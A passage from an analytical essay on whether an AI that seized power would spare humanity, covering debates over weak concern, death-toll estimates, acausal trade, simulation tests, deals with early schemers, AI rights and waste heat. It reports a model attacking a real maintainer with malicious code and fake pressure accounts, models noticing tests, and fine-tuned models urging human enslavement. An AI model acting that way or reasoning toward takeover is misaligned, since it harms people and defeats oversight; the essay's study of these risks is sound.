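The messiness Christiano relies on also weakens his argument, because it gives an AI as many chances to acquire a slight wish to harm people as a slight wish to spare them. If sparing humans takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, killing them doesn't take much either, so a tiny dislike could decide the matter as easily as a tiny kindness. He acknowledged this, writing that small preferences "one way or the other" would outweigh the incidental gains. Greenblatt thinks hostility is less likely than concern. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with strange preferences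 about them, but he expects that on reflection most AIs would want something less specific than a particular fate for the humans now alive.

### What training and reflection would leave

An AI that would set aside a billionth of its resources for others can do its training tasks as well as one that would set aside nothing, so Christiano thinks training would exert almost no pressure against weak concern. Whether such concern appears would depend on accidents of how a mind forms. He thinks it could appear in an AI, partly because developers train models to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people kindly or at least seeming to. Human kindness evolved without any such deliberate effort. He concludes that the difficulty of alignment can't by itself explain why AIs should be so much less kind than humans.

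In an earlier essay, Soares argued that kindness helped human ancestors mainly by making them easier to trust as allies, and that other traits can do the same. An AI could keep a reputation for honesty, make its thinking easy for others to inspect, or merge with its allies. He also suspects that human empathy arises because people model other minds with the same machinery they use for their own, which makes imagining someone else's pain painful. An AI with a different design might predict pain accurately without feeling any.

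Yudkowsky lists perhaps ten accidents behind human kindness, including the need to trade favours, a limited ability to track who is owed what, and the influence of religion. As Christiano summarizes the view, evolved aliens might have a 5 percent chance of being nice and AIs practically none. Christiano thought the list counted against this view. If ten separate accidents each contributed something, kindness has many possible sources, and another kind of mind would have accidents of its own. Totals of many small contributions also tend to vary less than any single contribution does, so humans are less likely to be outliers.

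Yudkowsky expects training for kindness to produce something that only resembles it. Evolution selected people for eating well and having children, but once they had the technology, they invented ice cream and condoms. Christiano accepts that this could happen to an AI's kindness. He thinks it could lower the chance of weak concern to 50 percent or somewhat less, but said that a chance near zero "seems like a joke".

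Christiano found one opposing argument more persuasive. Humans evolved when they weren't smart enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, and evolution has changed them little since. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, which could remove any kindness that earlier training had produced. Christiano thinks this would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage during training. He conceded that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability would eventually stop being kind. This may matter more as companies train AIs on competitive work, though even there, an AI that was only one-billionth kind would rarely lose business because of it.

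An AI's motives could also change after training. Soares expects a superintelligence to notice conflicts among its preferences and resolve them, with results that depend on small details of the process. He gives the example of a man who enjoys sneering at his opponents but has a slight doubt about it. The doubt eventually leads him to reform, even though the pleasure was much stronger. An AI's concern could disappear in a similar way. Suppose it feels concern only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If it noticed the inconsistency, it might extend the concern to everyone out of sight, as we would hope, or drop it altogether.

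Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, thinks that caring about "the preferences of existing weak agents" may turn out to be a confused idea, for humans as well as AIs. A person from an earlier age might have been shocked that people today do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People do nothing for them because they no longer think those words refer to anything, not because they have become harsher. A superintelligence might come to regard "what humans want" in the same way. Christiano replied that he did not believe humans would give up 99 percent of their kindness after long reflection, and that most people would doubt it too. Another participant argued that an AI that started with any kindness would see where its reflection was heading and steer it towards something it could still recognize as kind.

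That last argument seems right for an AI that reflects with care and has enough concern to bother protecting. It is less convincing for a preference that makes up a billionth of what the AI cares about, which the AI could lose through a careless simplification and hardly notice. But the man with the slight doubt shows that a weak preference can also end up deciding what someone does, so reflection does not clearly favour either side. A later contributor thought the exchange had been too abstract, because it covered all possible minds when the first powerful AIs would probably grow out of language models. Those models learn a good deal of niceness from human text and later training, which he thought substantially raised the odds of slight niceness. He also said that nobody has a good account of what a mind with many conflicting goals settles into.

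### Respecting boundaries

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these discussions, suggested an approach that mostly avoids the problem of working out what people want. As a first approximation, he said, an AI could treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give it some resources, and not intervene. The AI would need some view about which outside influences are acceptable, but it wouldn't need a theory of human happiness. Nesov connected this with research on boundaries, or "membranes", which is about what can come into contact with a system without corrupting it. If many kinds of minds would naturally arrive at the idea of a boundary, an AI might respect human boundaries without caring about humans in particular.

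Nesov's suggestion comes closer to describing a reserve than anything in the exchange between Christiano and Soares. It answers Soares's fish example, since an AI that respected boundaries would not try to improve anyone. However, it leaves open where the boundary would be. If the AI drew it around each human body, people would starve once the farms had gone. A boundary around Earth would have to let in sunlight and let out heat, and the AI would have to regard blocking the Sun as an intrusion even if it touched nothing on the planet. An AI that had seized power would also have crossed many human boundaries already, so the suggestion requires an AI that respects them only afterwards or has a very particular idea of which ones count.

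### Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates

Several people have estimated probabilities based on these considerations. Their figures are personal judgements, unsupported by experiments or records of past cases. Greenblatt called his essay "pretty low-effort notes", but it is useful because he gives a number for each step in the argument, so readers can see which steps matter.

He starts with a chance of about 85 percent that an AI which has taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 percent, because the AI might be very impatient, be racing against rivals, or never act on the motive. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 percent, which he rounds to 70. He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of a large motive, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. A motive that strong would usually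 overcome the obstacles, so he reduces the 20 percent to 15. Some AIs might not want rapid industrial expansion, which lowers the risk a little further. He ends with a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, and adds separate estimates for other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, extinction included |
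| An AI that actively wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Together the three rows give a chance of extinction a little under 25 percent, and he settles on 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points to the expected death toll. Overall, he estimates that about half of the people now alive would die if there were a takeover.

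The result depends mostly on the 85 percent estimate, which covers more than Christiano's argument because Greenblatt includes motives that come from trade with aliens or distant agents. The reader who supplied the example about stars put the total at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and gave only about 1 percent to concern that comes from training. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, using 12 percent instead of 85 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68 percent to about 10 percent.

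This reader argued that developers would have to get a great deal right for a superintelligence to retain concern for actual people, and that if they did, there would probably be no takeover. If an AI did take over, he thought, any remnant of concern would more likely lead it to run crude simulations of humans who praise it constantly. The argument is good evidence against strong concern, because an AI that cared a lot about people's wishes would not have seized power against them. It is weaker evidence against weak concern, because a preference that makes up a billionth of an AI's motives would not stop it from taking over. A takeover is therefore little evidence about whether the AI has such a preference.

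In a reply to Greenblatt's essay, John Clark Levin estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89 percent of humanity in expectation. He thinks superintelligence will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Across all futures, with or without a takeover, he gave a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of humanity, a 29 percent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, and an 8 percent chance of something in between. The 89 percent follows if the 63 percent are the futures without a takeover and about half of humanity dies in the middle cases. Because he groups the zoo-like outcome with extinction, his figures don't show how likely he thinks a small reserve is.

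Levin doubts that people would die passively as a side effect of industry. He thinks they would fight desperately if faced with boiling oceans, and the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that societies hold up under attack until their defences fail and then suffer enormous losses, like a city in a pandemic once its hospitals are full. He compares the range of outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone aboard. He expects misaligned AIs to be less rational than Greenblatt supposes, because models that defy people today often seem to have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona.

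The point about resistance matters if the AI is only somewhat stronger than its opponents. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources, and an AI that secure would not need to exterminate anyone. The airliner comparison illustrates Levin's view but does not support it, because nothing in a crash corresponds to an AI that wants to keep some passengers alive. His doubt about rationality is harder to answer, because Christiano's whole argument assumes that the AI would act sensibly on a very small preference, and a deluded AI might not.

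Christiano's estimate is close to Greenblatt's: about a 50 percent chance that a takeover kills billions. He thinks the most likely reason is war between AIs, because an AI that loses a few days to a rival can lose most of its share of the universe. Weak AIs might also kill people to win, and some AIs might have preferences that conflict with human survival. He thinks plain indifference is a less likely reason than any of these three. So even those with the lower estimates do not predict that weak concern would make a takeover safe.

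### Tests of current models

Researchers can at least test the AIs that exist. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, attacked real people during a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

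In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of these, the model usually agreed, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person, but it did not attack less often. Adding an instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. Later Claude models attacked less in a related test, but they also suspected more often that it was a test of alignment.

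*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested models' concern for animals rather than for humans. Models drove tractors and could swerve around an animal. Swerving usually took about 1 percent of a tank of fuel, which they could easily spare. When the instructions included a line saying that morality counted, five of six reasoning models ran over animals in under 6 percent of encounters. Without that line, all six did so in over 84 percent.

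Models express plenty of concern for people when asked. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), models from seven developers favoured humans over dogs more strongly than human adults did. But *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in Pakistan, and the wellbeing of some AIs above that of some humans. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that how much a model values one group relative to another typically shifts about 2.5-fold with the task, for example when the model is writing a news article. Narrow training can have a larger effect. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code without warning users, sometimes said in unrelated conversations that AIs should enslave humans.

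These results show that a model's stated concern is a poor guide to its actions, and that instructions or a little training can override that concern. They can't show whether a superintelligence would have weak concern. A model that won't give up 1 percent of its fuel for a pig might still give up a billionth, and no test so far could detect a preference that small. Tests of today's models also can't show which motives a far more capable AI would keep after revising them.

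## The view that others could give the AI a reason to spare Earth

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. People on a reserve would have little to offer, so the reward would have to come from aliens the AI meets later, civilizations it never meets, or someone running the AI's whole world as a test. Humans could also make a deal with the AI before a takeover, while they still have something to offer. In the notation of Yudkowsky's sunlight argument, the reward raises V, the value the AI places on sparing Earth, without changing the AI's aims.

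Christiano thinks others could give an AI strong reasons to spare Earth when it has so little to lose by doing so. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that humans would trade away much more than a billionth of a universe to survive, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. A sceptical reader of Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research put 5 to 10 percent on aliens giving an AI a reason to keep people, and about 1 percent on humans in other worlds doing so. These figures are guesses. Even those willing to trade for human survival might accept something that takes fewer resources than a living Earth, such as stored brain scans.

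### Alien buyers

Soares doubts most of these ideas but finds alien buyers plausible. An AI might scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case it met aliens who wanted them. Kind aliens could give the AI resources for its own goals in exchange for the scans, then give the scanned people somewhere to live. This would motivate the AI only if it believed it would meet someone who had enough resources to trade and who wanted these humans in particular. Greenblatt's reader thought the second condition was harder to meet, because the aliens would have to regret the loss of humanity in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for.

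Even if aliens would pay the AI for humanity, it would sell them stored scans instead of a preserved Earth if they accepted scans, because scans are cheaper to keep. The longer the AI had to wait for a buyer, the larger the difference in cost would be. David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would have reached Earth by now. The AI might therefore have to look after Earth for tens of millions of years before anyone came to pay for it.

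A living Earth has an advantage only if the aliens would not accept the scans. Chakrabarti (2025), an open letter to future AIs that updates a 2023 letter by James Miller and colleagues, suggests why they might not. Aliens might judge an AI by how it treated its makers, and they might be able to tell survivors from recreated people if they had picked up Earth's radio signals or were already watching the planet. An AI that destroyed humanity and rebuilt it for sale would then look untrustworthy. But Earth's broadcasts have travelled only about a hundred light years, so this part of the argument holds only if the watchers are very close or the AI is very cautious.

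Soares has a good answer to the point about reputation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A clever player cooperates with a partner whose choice depends on the player's, but betrays a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing regardless. Soares thinks that people who release an AI without being able to tell what it will do are like the rock. Advanced aliens would understand why the AI had betrayed them, and would not expect the same treatment if they could read the AI's mind and make their cooperation depend on what they found.

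That leaves aliens who object to the killing itself, as many humans would. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that preserving humanity is rational for an AI if it gives a non-negligible probability to future observers, including aliens, their AIs and simulators. The AI would give up so little by sparing Earth that a small probability might well be enough. But the relevant figure is the probability that observers want humans left alive on Earth, minus the probability that they want something incompatible with that. Soares expects that aliens who bought human minds would often have their own purposes for them, and that the people they bought would find the result strange.

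### Trade with civilizations the AI never meets

In acausal trade, the two sides never meet, and each relies only on its prediction of the other. Philosophers usually introduce the idea with Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it predicts that you will take just the second. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking only the second box yields $1 million × p on average, and taking both yields $1 million × (1 − p) + $1,000. Taking only the second box therefore yields more on average when p exceeds 50.05 percent. Some decision theorists would still take both, because the money is already in the boxes. If the predictor fills the second box regardless of its prediction, everyone should take both. Likewise, an AI would give something up for a distant partner only if it believed that the partner's behaviour depended on its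 own.

Of the AI's possible trading partners, other humans seem most likely to care about us. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches in which chance events turn out differently, and in some of them humanity may keep control of its AIs. Those survivors could devote a few of their planets to whatever our AI wants, such as paperclips, if AIs like it leave people alive in the branches those AIs have taken over. The AI would get several planets elsewhere in exchange for sparing one, and the survivors would save people very like themselves by giving up planets they would hardly miss. For the trade to work, the AI must believe that such survivors exist, that they can predict its behavior well enough, and that they will 

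devote the planets as agreed.

Soares doubts that the survivors in other branches would have enough to trade. In an essay arguing that decision theory will not rescue humanity, and in the discussion that followed, he pointed out that a 20 percent chance of success does not mean success in 20 percent of branches. We may be unsure only because we don't yet know how hard the problem is. If it is too hard for a civilization like ours, nearly every branch fails. Suppose success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. Then only one branch in 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, survives, and the reachable universe has roughly that many stars. Even if the survivors traded away everything they owned, they could not secure one star for each branch that failed.

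Matolcsi replied that there is no reason to count only the branches that split from ours after today. Those that split 200 years ago also contain human civilizations that might build AI, with different people in charge and perhaps much better odds. Greenblatt used Soares's own career as an example, supposing that the chance of disaster would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never been born. Whether he or a sibling was born depended on roughly one quantum coin toss about 35 years ago, so that single toss would have changed the odds by vastly more than one part in 2^75. Soares agreed that chance events can change a great deal over fifty years, which is long enough to replace much of the population. He still thought that if Earth is doomed, 75 lucky tosses starting now would probably not save it.

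Going further back brings in civilizations with more resources, but they have less reason to care about us specifically and many more failed worlds to rescue. Greenblatt responds by treating the arrangement as insurance. Every young civilization, human or alien, is unsure whether it will control its AIs, so each has reason to adopt a policy of helping the failures if it succeeds, by giving resources to AIs that spare them. He guesses that evolved species end up with about half of all resources, but thinks the scheme could work even if they got a thousandth, because an amount equal to about one hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to prevent the killing.

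Soares thinks the successful civilizations would usually have better uses for their wealth than this trade. If they want more flourishing people, they can support more of them with the same resources in their own universe, where no AI keeps a share. They would also face competing offers, since an AI in one failed world might give resources to an AI in another for turning its last planet into staples. Matolcsi accepts that somebody who cares only about the total amount of happiness would refuse the trade. But he is willing to give up several planets so that his friends and their children aren't killed in a less fortunate world, and he thinks a decent future would let people like him do so. He needs only a small minority to agree, because the trade would take so few of their civilization's resources.

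Whether the trade would save a living Earth depends on the same difference in motives. Soares suggests that distant survivors might offer the AI nothing and instead run "rescue simulations" that recreate the people who died. Habryka wasn't sure that he would use any resources to prevent extinction in other universes when he could rebuild Earth in his own. Someone who only wants such people to exist can recreate them, so only someone who minds that particular people die where they are has a reason to trade for the original planet. Matolcsi's concern for his friends is a motive of this second kind.

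A looser form of the idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, doesn't require a particular partner. An AI would treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere choose, so it would do a little to promote other agents' values, expecting them to do the same for its own. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilization. Soares said it had seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he looked at it closely. It also requires the AI to accept a disputed theory of rational choice, and nobody can assume that the first AI to take power will accept it.

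### A world that might be a test

Matolcsi's main proposal was meant to work on an AI that has no interest in such theories. He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed it under the name "anthropic capture". If humans keep control of their AIs and spread through space, Matolcsi wants them to run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the people outside watch what it does.

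To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building a rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite itself so that neither it nor its successors will interfere with human life on Earth for at least a billion years, except to stop humanity from wiping itself out. It must do this before it makes itself much smarter or starts testing whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets outside the simulation, while one that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on. An AI in the real world can't be sure at first that it isn't being watched, and it will already have bound itself not to interfere by the time it is sure.

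| | If the world is real | If the world is a test |
|---|---|---|
| The AI spares people | Loses 1 planet | Gains 10 planets |
| The AI uses Earth | Loses nothing | Gains almost nothing |

Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in a test, R the number of planets it gains there by sparing people, and c the number it loses by sparing them in the real world. Sparing people is the better bet when

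pR > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (R + c).

With R = 10 and c = 1, the AI should spare Earth if it thinks the chance of a test is more than 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. At even odds, it would expect to gain five planets and lose half of one. Sparing Earth could delay the AI's expansion, so its true loss may be much more than a planet. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of R to c, and Matolcsi would raise the reward in proportion to the loss.

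Unusually, he also says what he would offer for alternatives that take less from the AI. He would give ten planets for leaving everyone alone on Earth, reduced in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, and two for permanently leaving some human population alive and free. He would give at most two to an AI that killed everyone but ran their brain scans in a virtual world. If keeping the scans takes almost no resources, an AI that chose them would expect at most 2p planets, while one that spared Earth would expect 10p − (1 − p). Sparing Earth is therefore the better choice when p is above 1 in 9, or about 11 percent. This result depends on his offering more for a living Earth than for scans, and an AI would have to guess whether the actual simulators shared that preference.

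The right value of p is harder to determine. Suppose humans keep control in one world out of 100, and that world runs 1,000 tests. An AI that simply counted cases would find 1,000 tests for every 99 real takeovers and put the chance of a test at 91 percent. Soares, Habryka and Greenblatt all objected that the number of tests should make no difference to an AI that wants as many planets as possible across all the worlds. If AIs like it spare people everywhere, they lose 99 planets and gain 10,000, but a single test with a prize of 10,000 planets would have the same result. For such an AI, the simulations are just a way to carry out an acausal trade, and the survivors must still be numerous or rich enough to provide their side of it. If only one branch in 2^75 survives, they would need to offer about 4 × 10^22 planets in exchange for one in each of the others.

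Matolcsi largely agreed, but said that the first AI to take over might not reason like that. It might give little thought to distant worlds but still worry about its own situation. Running many tests takes few resources compared with the rewards, so he would run them in case they helped. This is a reasonable hedge, but it makes the scheme depend on the AI thinking in a particular way. Soares argued that any success would be due mainly to the AI having the right quirk.

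The AI would also have to think that the people running the test wanted what Matolcsi wants. Soares asked why they should reward kindness to humans rather than skill at pursuing one's own goals, or a fondness for corkscrews. Matolcsi replied that descendants of Earth have the most obvious reason to simulate this moment in Earth's history. But Bostrom, in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, expects that any very advanced power could run vast numbers of simulations of human-like histories, and such powers might have many purposes. An AI that had already won could even run its own tests that reward younger versions of itself for ignoring humans. Matolcsi thinks humans could outbid it, because some of them would give up far more than a planet to save Earth, while an AI that cares only about how many planets it gets would not.

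Soares also expects a superintelligence to be able to tell the real world from a simulation, because reality has far more computing power than any simulation inside it and because it might be very hard to fake how a stock market full of human traders would react to superintelligent trades. This objection is strong against tests that developers run today, but weaker against a civilization with the resources of many galaxies, which could control what a young AI sees and perhaps what it thinks. In a later exchange with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that he had been wrong to think such a civilization could not make its offer convincing, because it could wait for real evolved species to build dangerous AIs and use those as its sample. But he said that a civilization that was physically present might as well reveal itself and buy the people openly. In his view the scheme therefore amounts to selling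 humans to aliens, and he accepted only that the share of aliens who would act out of an obligation like Matolcsi's was "not vanishingly small".

Another difficulty is that nobody can make the promise binding. One commenter compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend his adult fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a solemn childhood promise if it took only one hundred-millionth of his money. He promised to support the plan if no serious objection appeared, and he published the post partly because a future AI might read it and take it as evidence. Another reader pointed out that the AI doesn't need to be certain of the reward. If it thought there was only an even chance that anyone would keep the promise, the expected reward would fall from ten planets to five, which is still enough at moderate values of p.

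### Bargains made before a takeover

Humans themselves could give an AI that has not yet taken over a reason to spare Earth, by offering it money, computing power or a share of space in return for not seizing the rest. If the bargain holds, humans still own the planet, so there is no need to explain why the AI would keep a living Earth instead of brain scans. Humans might agree to keep only the solar system and let AIs have the other stars. The solar system would then be a reserve that humans had consented to, and under Redwood Research's definition the arrangement would not be a takeover.

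Soares's objection is that an AI gains by breaking a promise if nobody can tell in advance that it will. Suppose you have a dangerous AI locked in a box, and it offers you half the universe for letting it out. You can't fully understand its code, but you think there is a 50 percent chance that it is honest. That gives you a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than waiting for somebody else's AI to escape, so you open the box. But you would also have opened it for a liar that looked the same to you, and the liar would keep the whole universe instead of half. Honesty benefits the AI only if your decision depends on what it will actually do later. Soares argues that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to predict that could probably build an AI that wanted to help. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another supplement to their book, that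 nobody could punish a superintelligence for going back on its word.

Most recent proposals avoid this problem by dealing with weaker AIs and having humans pay afterwards. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about AIs that have less than a 1 percent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Humans would ask such an AI to admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or point out security holes. In exchange, they would give money to a foundation charged with furthering the AI's interests, holding most of it back until they could check what the AI had done. The aim is to prevent a later, stronger AI from taking over.

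How much humans must offer depends on how the AI values resources. Let s be the AI's chance of a successful takeover, t the probability it assigns to humans keeping their promise, and x the share of the universe on offer. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and gets nothing after a failed attempt, it will accept only if tx > s. If s is greater than t, even an offer of the whole universe is too small. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, gives an example in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*. Humans sincerely offer half the universe, there is a 50 percent chance that they will follow through, and the AI discounts the offer by another half because it can't be sure of its evidence. The offer is worth 12.5 percent of the universe to the AI, which could deter an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success.

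An AI that soon has enough would settle for much less. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have roughly the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. If a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and humans have a 51 percent chance of keeping their word, the AI will cooperate when

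0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

where x is now a payment in dollars. The answer is about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year. This looks absurdly cheap, and it depends entirely on the training having worked. It also fails for an AI that is more confident of winning than of getting paid, as Forethought acknowledges, so it offers no protection from an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of victory.

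Deals with AI have had a little practical testing. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Greenblatt and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to raise its objection with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Trust is another obstacle, because developers routinely place models in invented situations to see how they behave, and a model has little way of telling a real offer from a test. A badly designed reward could also backfire. If developers pay $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme and save the evidence to sell later.

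Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that legal rights would give AIs a reason not to attack humans. Under current law, they say, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other first. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. The two sides could then make many small trades, and each would lose future gains if it attacked. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, they prefer this to a simple promise of peace because such a promise could collapse after a slight change in the balance of power.

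Other authors disagree about which rights AIs need. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computers it needs to exist. Critics of AI rights worry that such protections would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already resolve conflicts between human rights and could resolve this one too.

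Whether this would protect Earth in the long run depends on how much AIs keep gaining from trade with people. A superintelligence might gain as little from trade as the vastly more productive Freedonia did in Yudkowsky's example, and would then have little to lose by ending it. Rights might last longer if AIs also relied on them in dealing with one another, as Assadi argues. Otherwise, the bargain is safest while AIs still need humans, and it would have to produce more lasting protection, such as successors that actually care about people, before that period ended.

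## Heat from AI industry on Earth

An AI with a reason to spare Earth would still have to keep the planet livable while it built its industry. Christiano told Soares that climate damage from rapid industrial growth was a much more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm. Factories that kept doubling on Earth would overheat it long before the AI could use most of the Sun's output, which supports his view. The AI could avoid emitting carbon dioxide by not burning fossil fuels, but its factories would still produce heat.

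### Why energy use ends as heat

The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, asked how long a civilization can keep increasing its energy use before it makes its planet unlivable. They start from the second law of thermodynamics, under which every machine that turns energy into useful work loses some of that energy as heat. Nearly all the useful work soon becomes heat too. A car's motion warms its brakes, tyres and the air, and a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. The exceptions, such as energy stored in a finished product or light that escapes into space, are usually small.

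Balbi and Lingam therefore treat waste heat as equal to energy use. Their conclusions don't depend much on this assumption. If only a tenth of the energy ended up as heat, a growing industry could double only 3.3 more times before it warmed the planet by the same amount.

Human energy use currently adds only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with about 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have released.

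### The energy balance

In Balbi and Lingam's model, a planet at a steady temperature obeys

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

The left side is the heat coming in. S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and the 4 appears because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Q is industry's waste heat per square metre. The right side is the heat going out. T is the surface temperature in kelvins (K), which are the same size as Celsius degrees but start from absolute zero, and σ is a physical constant that relates temperature to radiation. The factor τ accounts for the greenhouse effect. If the atmosphere absorbs a fraction ε of the surface's infrared and sends half of that back down, then τ = 1 − ε/2.

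Let T₀ be the temperature without industry, about 288 K, and let x be the waste heat as a fraction of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Dividing the equation with industry by the one without it cancels τ and σ, and the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1].

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. The table starts from present human energy use of 2 × 10^13 watts.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Watts | Warming | Doublings from present use |
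|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 × 10^15 | 0.7 K | 5.9 |
| 10% | 1.2 × 10^16 | 7 K | 9.2 |
| 18% | 2.1 × 10^16 | 12 K | 10.1 |
| 72% | 8.7 × 10^16 | 42 K | 12.1 |
| 100% | 1.2 × 10^17 | 55 K | 12.6 |
| 181% | 2.2 × 10^17 | 85 K | 13.4 |

An industry that doubled every year would reach 1 percent in about six years and 10 percent in about nine. If it doubled every month, it would reach those levels in about six and nine months.

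Balbi and Lingam take their danger points from earlier research. A rapid warming of about 6 K might collapse biodiversity worldwide. At 12 K, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 K, so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans to space. In the last row of the table, the average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water. After only three or four doublings, a warming smaller than the one people have already caused could become large enough to destroy most ecosystems.

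The formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground. When Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 K and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The gap could be larger for the whole planet. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide has about the same effect as a 1.6 percent increase in absorbed sunlight. The formula gives a little over 1 K of warming for that increase, but climate scientists' central estimate is about 3 K.

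The ocean would delay the warming. Wind and waves keep roughly the top 70 metres of the sea mixed, and that layer takes about 10^23 joules to warm by 1 K. By a rough calculation, warming would lag the table's figures by a little over a year if industry doubled every year, and by about four months if it doubled every month. Land would warm sooner, especially around the factories.

Waste heat stops when the machines stop, unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. If an industry doubled monthly until it reached 10 percent and the AI then moved all of it off the planet, it would have released only enough heat to warm the top layer of the sea by about half a kelvin. A short burst of heavy industry could therefore be survivable, provided that the AI left on time. Another four or five months of doubling would remove most of that safety margin.

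### Freitas's limits for self-copying machines

In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Robert Freitas estimated how much heat machines built molecule by molecule could release. He proposed a limit of about 10^15 watts for everything on Earth, which he called a fairly liberal estimate. That is 50 times present energy use, and the formula gives a warming of about 0.6 K. He added that people might insist on a limit of about 10^13 watts to protect the environment better, which was the level of energy use in the late 1990s and is half the present level.

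A sunshade in orbit could probably offset small amounts of industrial heat. Blocking 1 percent of sunlight would roughly cancel a 1 percent increase in heat, and plants could probably cope with the loss of light. Freitas thought a sunshade could not raise the limit because it would devastate photosynthesis, which seems overstated for small amounts of heat. Balbi and Lingam list sunshades and reflective particles as possible remedies. But the shade would have to double each time the industry doubled, and would soon block much of the light that plants use. Freitas also calculated that removing every greenhouse gas from the air, which would wreck the present ecology, would raise the limit by at most a factor of 10 to 20, enough for about four more doublings.

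In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) considered tiny robots that feed on living things and turn them into more robots. If heat were not a limit, robots that copied themselves every 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in about two hours. But he estimated that building each kilogram of robot would release about 100 million joules. If the robots kept warming to about 4 K, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. If they let the average surface temperature reach the boiling point of water, their final doubling would still take about 12 days.

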